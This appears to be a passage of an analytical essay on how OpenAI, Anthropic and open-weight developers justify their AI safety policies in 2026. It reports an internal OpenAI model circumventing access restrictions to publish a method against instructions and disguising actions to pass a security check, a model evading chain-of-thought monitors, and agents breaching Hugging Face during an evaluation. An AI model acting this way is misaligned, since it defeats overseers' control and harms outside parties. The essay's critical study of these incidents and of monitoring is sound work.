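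But the same formula shows that OpenAI would need only a small fraction of that audience. Three million conversations give a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, and a quarter of one percent of the users could supply them in a week. A limited trial can therefore find most rare faults if its participants resemble users as a whole. They usually don't, which is the best remaining argument for wide release. Criminals are unlikely to join a trial in which the company knows their names, and nobody can list in advance everything a billion people will use a model for.

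### Four premises

OpenAI's argument works only if the developer can see the harm a model does, the early harm is small, the lessons apply to the next model, and the developer can take a release back.

OpenAI can watch how people use its own services, so it notices spam fairly easily. It sees much less of what happens afterwards. In 2022 OpenAI admitted that it did not understand its models' net effect on work well, and it asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing. A newer problem is that its monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often, so there may be less harm to see, but OpenAI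 could count on seeing harm more in 2022 than it can now.

Early harm stays small if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Nolan reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) that Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. Trager doubts that OpenAI's models will differ that little from one to the next. thezvi lists five OpenAI releases that already felt like jumps.

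OpenAI's own ratings support those who doubt that releasing models makes them safer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company released its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability in February 2026. By September it had rated Astra "Critical", its top level. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Progress over those seven months may well have been continuous, but the first serious misuse of a new ability could still be large.

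Some lessons clearly carry over. OpenAI improved its defences against cyber misuse with each launch. On one set of attempts to trick its models into helping, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. Others become outdated, as when many of the industry's safety controls, which judge one action at a time, became inadequate once models could work alone for days. The 2025 statement concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

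A company can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, and information that a model has made public is just as hard to recall. In 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models posted a new training method on a public website, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants in a public contest had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. If the method had been a way to attack banks, closing the posting would have done little to prevent the attacks. Withdrawing a model also becomes more expensive as more customers depend on it. thezvi accepts iterative deployment for now, with precautions, but argues that it is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

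### A trial inside the company

The public posting came from a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry that spring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when the company allowed limited internal use of the model.

Earlier models usually stopped when a security restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. It had instructions to share the training method only inside the company, but it spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check stopped it, the model disguised its actions to get past. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so controls on single actions could miss the pattern.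 OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions poorly during long tasks and trained this one to retain them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

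OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience does support part of that doctrine, since a lab that relied only on tests would have missed the problem. But the use was internal, and the company was watching and could stop it, so the case supports limited trials. It also gives a reason to delay public release, because outside customers would otherwise have met the same faults, in far greater numbers, before the new monitor existed. Problems that only public use could have revealed, such as spammers' use of GPT-3, are better evidence for public release than the July incidents.

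In a more serious failure that summer, which did not involve a release, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every use of a model with tools. So a lab can discover serious faults without releasing a model, but people outside the lab can still be harmed.

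### GPT-2 and Miles Brundage's complaint

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld it because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company published a much smaller version instead. In May it published a larger one and called the plan a staged release, meant to give people time to study each version and its effects before the next. It published the full model in November.

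Each stage of the release informed the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

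In its 2025 statement, OpenAI instead presents GPT-2 as an example of the exaggerated caution that made sense when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting history. According to Nolan, he said that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He feared that, under the new account, anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the rule would be to "just keep shipping".

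The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. The February announcement lists ordinary abuses of fake text and does not discuss a sudden arrival of AGI. The May update describes learning in stages, which is very close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. Brundage overstates his case a little, because in February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. He also co-wrote the announcement, so he had his own work to defend.

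The dispute matters because the same idea can support opposite decisions. In 2019, OpenAI gave learning by stages as a reason to release a model slowly, but by 2025 it was using the idea mainly as a reason to release. The change can reasonably be defended, because OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2's weights after publishing them, whereas it can switch off a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not make that argument in its 2025 statement, though it did say it might limit a future model to trusted users or constrained settings if the risks became unacceptable.

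### When OpenAI's rules call for holding back

OpenAI's written policy requires safeguards against the worst dangers before release, rather than relying on lessons learned from release. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, now sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar progression, in which developers contain a model during research, test and monitor it in internal use, and protect against misuse when they release it.

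The Framework leaves much to judgement, starting with what "sufficiently" means. A group of safety leaders makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, makes the final decision. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out that the Framework did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about a Critical model. When Astra approached that level in August 2026, the company had to work out many of the details while developing the model, and it announced that it would revise the Framework.

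The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, matters mostly after release. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This may help with the problem of lessons that expire, because general values can cover situations that specific rules miss.

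OpenAI's safety research has also produced models that customers want. In 2022 the company reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred its models trained to follow users' intentions, work its researchers had started in order to solve long-term safety problems. In the same article, OpenAI admitted that safety and sales would sometimes conflict. More powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, and the company would lose immediate profits while it waited.

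### Fit with the business

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). 孙 reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said consumers and businesses each supplied about half.

Both halves depend on letting outsiders use the models, so a company with these products has reason to release models often. It also has reason to keep the weights of its best models private, because customers who could run those models themselves would have less reason to pay. Iterative deployment justifies both choices, since the developer learns from frequent releases and can withdraw a model that goes wrong if its weights are private. The philosophy therefore passes FIT easily, though OpenAI has also released some open-weight models.

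The free version of ChatGPT serves OpenAI's business less obviously. Only about one weekly user in twelve pays, and by the end of August advertising was bringing in about $1 billion a year, or 2 to 3 percent of revenue, so OpenAI earns little directly from most users. Serving them anyway is consistent with OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which calls democratised access to AI "the best path forward". But free users can become subscribers, and a larger audience attracts advertisers. OpenAI gained about 200 million free users and 22 million paying ones in the third quarter. It also had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it needs investors who believe in its growth.

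The same release plan can also serve both safety and sales. Suppose a lab offered a new product first to its highest-paying subscribers. Starting with a smaller group is sensible, but a lab that designed the trial only for safety would probably choose people who were careful or easy to monitor.

### Change over time

In 2019, a year before it had a commercial product, OpenAI held back its best model, GPT-2, and released it in stages, so its belief in learning through staged release came before its business. But its claims for release grew as its business did, much as the Navy's claims for Polaris grew as the planned fleet went from six submarines to 45. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through private trials and a waiting list, which it ended once it felt able to detect misuse. After ChatGPT, it argued that release itself helped to make AI safe. The company's commercial interests could explain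 this sequence, but its improved monitoring and the absence of the feared wave of GPT-2 abuse could explain much of it too.

OpenAI's staff also changed. Three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic. Jan Leike, who wrote the 2022 article on the lessons of deployment with Brundage and others, left in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. These departures were selective, so agreement among those who stayed is weaker evidence for OpenAI's philosophy.

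A better test of CHANGE may be under way. Friar said that business revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue grew by 20 percent. If each is now about $5 billion, businesses supplied roughly 37 percent of revenue in the second quarter and 50 percent in the third. CNAS noted that businesses are more cautious buyers than consumers, so if OpenAI's philosophy follows its product, the company should begin to put more weight on control and reliability and less on access for everyone. OpenAI announced much stricter monitoring in August, but the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's new abilities are likelier reasons for that than the shift in sales.

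### What OpenAI has given up

Iterative deployment costs OpenAI money mainly when the evidence tells it to wait. These are the main occasions on which it has delayed or limited a model:

| When | What OpenAI held back | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | The full GPT-2 | Goodwill among researchers, but no sales |
| From June 2020 | GPT-3, through private trials and a waiting list | Early customers |
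| Mid-2026 | Internal use of the long-running model | Staff access to a powerful research tool |
| Summer 2026 | Two weeks of training on its newest models, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Research time |
| September 2026 | Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, for all but a small group of testers | Some sales and some useful security work |

OpenAI's safeguards caused real losses in 2026. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research. It also estimated that monitoring models added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

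OpenAI had been less willing to commit resources to safety research that wasn't tied to a product launch. It had promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that the company never kept the promise. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast suggests that OpenAI commits resources to safety more readily when it can't sell a product without doing so.

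OpenAI also delayed Astra only briefly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and OpenAI released the model broadly 27 days later. Waiting a few weeks also protects the business, because a major cyberattack by Astra would have frightened away the corporate customers who were driving OpenAI's growth. Short delays therefore don't show whether the company is following a sincere safety philosophy or ordinary commercial prudence. It would be much better evidence of sincerity if OpenAI kept a finished model from its customers for many months while a rival sold a similar one with weaker safeguards. The Framework's clause about rivals could let the company avoid such a delay.

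## What does Anthropic's responsible scaling require, and does it suit its business?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do, even if the delays were long and expensive. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, but still chose to delay its next model nine months later.

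### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic wrote the policy for dangers that did not exist yet. Language models in 2023 were mostly chat programs, and nobody knew which new abilities would arrive first. The company therefore made conditional promises, which Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready for it.

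For example, a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not have the safeguards ready in time, it had to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate measures.

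Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not know what those models would be like. It expected that some later safeguards, such as stopping a hostile government from misusing a model, might be beyond any single company's ability. It hoped that by then the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

Part of the plan worked. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But the thresholds proved much harder to measure than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test doesn't show that a model could guide someone through real laboratory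 work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models existed by the time they ended.

An if-then rule can only be applied as written when it is clear whether its condition has been met, and the tests did not settle that. Anthropic reports that it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases, which was the cautious choice. But the company could afford the ASL-3 safeguards, so these cases don't show what it would have done at a level where it could not afford them.

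### Why a cautious lab builds the most capable models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains why a company worried about AI would still build it. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not prevent it. He thinks the danger depends heavily on how developers build it, so a careful company can reduce the total danger by inventing safeguards that others copy and by making caution attractive to staff and customers. He calls this a race to the top. He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

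Safety researchers also need advanced models to study. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compared studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to learning human psychology from bacteria, because those models could not deceive people or act on their own in any serious way. That is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but a weaker reason for their employer to build them first, since a lab a few months behind would have nearly as much to study.

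Influence is the better argument for being first. Amodei thinks a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but he concedes that it can also influence them from behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's success makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are far too weak, so he considers this a bad trade.

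The disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Let a be the chance that things go well if the careful lab leads, b the chance if another lab leads, and q the chance that the careful lab will lead if it competes. Competing may also make everyone hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by some amount d. The careful lab should then compete only if

q(a − b) > d

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suggested 80 percent for a and 60 percent for b. If the careful lab has a one in three chance of leading, competing gains about 7 percentage points, and it would be a mistake if the race itself took away more than that. Nobody has a good way to measure these numbers, and the people who estimate them at Anthropic also own shares in the company, whose value depends on the answer.

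*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argues that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force the race. Soares does not claim to know whether competing is right. Eleven days after the post, Amodei proposed laws that would slow every American lab, which partly meets Soares's demand.

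### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic explained the change by pointing to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all the labs slowed down, but a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

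The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do:

| If a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
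| Help expert teams make new weapons worse than COVID-19 | Apply such safeguards to more uses, and warn policymakers about the likeliest routes | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that could stop most states |
| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Argue strongly that models will not do this |
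| Automate or greatly speed up top-level research | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and test models' alignment and the company's own safeguards | Argue strongly that neither states nor the company's own staff could misuse the model, and that it has no dangerous goals |

For the gravest dangers, the middle column describes work to be done, while the last column describes results. Anthropic could finish all the work and still be unable to show that its model is safe from theft by a foreign government. The old policy implied that Anthropic would then stop, but the new one lets it continue. Anthropic points out that the research institute RAND considers the highest of RAND's security standards for model weights "currently not possible". Keeping the old promise might therefore have meant stopping for years.

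In exchange, Anthropic offered mostly information. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes among its main claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, but that catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If Anthropic wanted the reports to serve as advertising, it would probably have chosen a more comforting phrase.

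Anthropic also keeps a public list of nonbinding safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and has met some of them. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of its target. Anthropic judged that success itself, by comparing what the system found with what outsiders found in its paid bug-hunting programmes.

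### Who decides when the rules apply

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether development should go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the same danger, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission.

Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and left out information that a safety researcher would need. People within Anthropic's governance made both judgements. The reviewers had considerable freedom, since they could not have a financial stake in Anthropic, would see a nearly complete report, and could publish their criticisms. But Anthropic still has some incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold, though it is weaker than before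 because such a declaration now brings in an outside reviewer, whereas it could once halt the company's work.

An appendix on competitors still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must match their protections before it continues. Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to adopt any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

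The appendix requires no delay when Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival. This is probably the usual case, since Amodei describes the leading American labs as rarely more than a few months apart. The two situations in which the appendix requires a delay are also those in which delaying would lose Anthropic the fewest customers, because its rivals would be either far behind or taking similar precautions. The collective action argument supports the same rule, since a pause does little good if it lets a careless rival take the lead. Because the rule fits both this argument and Anthropic's commercial interest, the appendix can't show which one Anthropic followed.

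### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Some changes gave outsiders more power. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" for safety in cases the appendix does not cover. Another change reduced openness inside the company. Anthropic now has to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

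Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research, which it rewrote in February, April and July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help has doubled the rate of progress. Gains multiply, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a lab normally gains a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another 3 from better methods, or 9 in all. At double the rate, it would gain a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

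The July version adds that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose that chips ran short and people alone would have managed only a factor of 3 in a year, but AI systems doing research raised it to 9. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the lab would not have crossed the threshold because it would be moving no faster than it used to. Anthropic added this requirement because it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. The reasoning is sound, but the requirement makes the threshold harder to reach.

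Anthropic may nevertheless be close to it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator to which the company gave access, found Anthropic's models improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR's measure is narrower than the policy's and uses a different baseline. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy.

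### The charge of a broken promise

Some people concluded in February that Anthropic had gone back on its word. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the company failed to correct readers who believed its promise to pause was binding. But they point to a footnote that would have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if its competitors did not have similar ones. In their view, this made all of its old commitments conditional in principle.

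The footnote's history supports the critics more than the company. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in October 2024 to cover any rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic left this out of the policy's list of that version's most notable changes, where it described the update as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Anyone who relied on the 2023 promise had good reason to think it was nearly unconditional.

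Anthropic says in its defence that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but chose to admit the difficulty instead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of this reasoning, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would rather have an honest policy than one the company would not follow.

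That is a good defence of how Anthropic made the change, but a weaker one of the change itself, because Anthropic could always have paused, however expensive that was. It had also foreseen in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and the pause was meant for exactly that case. It later learned that governments were slow to act, so a pause by one company would probably have achieved less than it had hoped. Anthropic did at least withdraw the promise openly, before it had to choose between keeping it and breaking it.

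### Who pays for caution?

Anthropic sells largely to businesses, such as the accounting firm KPMG, which in 2026 made Claude available to its more than 276,000 employees. A firm that handles its clients' accounts has obvious reasons to want a model that doesn't leak information, invent figures or ignore instructions. Such a firm would pay for much of Anthropic's testing, monitoring and security even if nobody worried about a catastrophe, so Anthropic's philosophy passes FIT on that work.

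But the policy mainly addresses harm to people other than Anthropic's customers. KPMG gains almost nothing when Claude refuses to help a stranger make a virus, and the filters that cause the refusal may sometimes block a paying customer's harmless question. Customers also want the newest model, so a long pause would have driven some of them to rivals. The old policy's strictest requirement was therefore the one that suited Anthropic's business least, and version 3.0 relaxed it.

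Anthropic's interest may also explain its calls for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that when Amodei made his proposal in September, his company was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares based on a possible market of $30 trillion. A leader gains more than its rivals from a rule that keeps everyone in their present order. But Karpf also reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who run competing labs, responded favourably. They would have had the most reason to object if the proposal served only the leader.

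### Fable and Mythos

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

This is a sensible safeguard. A biologist who studies dangerous viruses needs answers that Anthropic should not give to just anyone, and checking who is asking is better than refusing everyone. Companies also commonly sell products this way, offering a restricted version to the public and the full one to customers with special needs. The stricter the filters on Fable, the more a laboratory will want Mythos, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep the filters strict, which in this case is also the safe thing to do.

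How Anthropic chooses customers can help separate the two motives. A company that wanted only revenue would give the full version to whoever paid most. In October 2024, two years before this release, Anthropic proposed to judge applicants for exemptions by their trustworthiness and how beneficial their work was. Payment was not among the main criteria. The safeguard seems to have come before the product, at least on paper. But OpenAI, which has a different safety philosophy, also limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group. Perhaps any lab would restrict access once its model was dangerous enough, whatever it believed about scaling.

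### Delays and lost sales

Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint was delaying the public release of an earlier Mythos model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei revealed in October that the company had trained a Mythos-class model by February. Because its defences against cyber misuse were not ready, the company gave access only to a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their own security. It released the model to the public in June. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control.

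Anthropic's four-month wait was much longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the model's release. As with Astra, commercial prudence may explain part of the wait. Anthropic also seems to have been ahead at the time, so it gave up part of its lead rather than its place in the market. Even so, forgoing four months of sales of its best model was a serious loss for a company with rivals a few months behind.

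The scaling policy did not require any of this. Cyberattacks were never a formal threshold in the policy, and version 3.0 removed even the references to them. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same month that, by Amodei's account, it had a model it thought too dangerous to release, and it then held the model back anyway.

Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine ways Anthropic was behaving like any other company in the race. 凤凰网's account of the list includes $500 billion of orders for computing power, a secret team designing chips, and quiet changes to safety commitments. Calvin argued that Anthropic's employees would have treated the same list as proof of greed if it had described OpenAI. His point about the computing orders is strong, because a company with bills that large can't go without sales for long.

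On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as a further experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

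If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of the lead. Amodei thinks American labs are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. These are significant losses if the delay is real, but one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay. RogerDearnaley noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, in which case Anthropic lost little ground to its main rival.

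Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. One day's trading can't show why the shares rose, but it provides no evidence that the delay cost shareholders money.

### Did interest or experience change the policy?

If commercial interest was influencing the policy, Anthropic should have loosened its rules just as they were about to become burdensome. That happened at least twice. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, the next research threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in detail how it had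 made the model safe. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

Anthropic had reasons both times. It argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from a few employees stealing the weights. On the day it ruled on Opus 4.6, it published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, which covered some of what the threshold would have required. A company that only wanted to avoid the work probably wouldn't have done part of it voluntarily.

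If Anthropic was revising the policy in response to experience, the changes should address problems it had met, and some should make its work harder. There is evidence for this too. The original policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. By contrast, the trust's new powers over outside review brought the company no obvious commercial benefit.

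Experience is a good explanation for why Anthropic had to rewrite its thresholds, since it plainly could not measure them as it had hoped. It is a weaker explanation for why the company responded to uncertain measurements by giving itself more discretion. Anthropic could instead have lowered the thresholds, or kept the pause and specified what kind of doubt would trigger it. The collective action argument was also available in 2023, when a pause was a distant prospect, but it became decisive only when a pause was close enough to matter. Similarly, the Navy did not ask for a force that could deter on its own until it had a missile to build it with.

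However, Anthropic's business interest was not enough to predict the four months without Mythos or the delay in November. Its managers chose both, though no written rule required either. Their judgement is now a better guide than the policy to what the company will do at the next threshold, and they have answered to public shareholders since November.

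## Why do open-weight developers say openness is safer, and what do they gain from it?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or switch it off. Many companies nevertheless argue that AI is safer when developers publish weights.

Open-weight developers had reason to argue loudly in July 2026 that openness is safer. Moonshot, a Beijing company, had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free for anyone to download. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including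 Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI; Anthropic did not sign.

In the text that Microsoft (2026) published, the signatories wrote that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that outsiders can find and fix faults in open models, that defenders gain from wide access, and that leaving advanced AI with a few companies is risky. Supporters of open weights usually add that one more open model adds little to what criminals can already do. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

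### Can outsiders repair an open model?

The signatories compared open models to open-source software, which many programmers examine for faults. The comparison only partly works, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can find a fault by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Outsiders who have the weights can still measure what happens inside a model as it answers, change part of it, and see how the answers change. A company's paid service usually doesn't allow this.

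Andy Arditi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2024 on 13 open chat models. They found that each model's refusals depended largely on a single pattern in its internal activity, and that the model rarely refused harmful requests without it. The finding helped explain why safety training is fragile and also made that training easier to undo.

The main objection to open weights is that developers can't control how people use a model after releasing it. As CNAS points out, anyone with enough technical skill can remove an open model's safeguards. The developer can't watch for misuse or close a criminal's account. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. This matters less with ordinary software, because a faulty program usually endangers the people who run it, so they want the correction, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a crime will keep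 the old version.

One reply is that developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with about 7 billion parameters. The models largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to teach them the missing material, and they were not noticeably worse at other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether a person wants to fix it or exploit it.

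### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest case that openness helps defenders in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026. If only one person had a superhuman hacking system, he wrote, they could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, people would use it to harden their systems and all become more secure. He gave one good example, Hugging Face, which he said had relied on open models to patch its systems after a security incident. OpenAI's agents had caused that incident, so Hugging Face was using open models to defend itself against a closed lab's agents.

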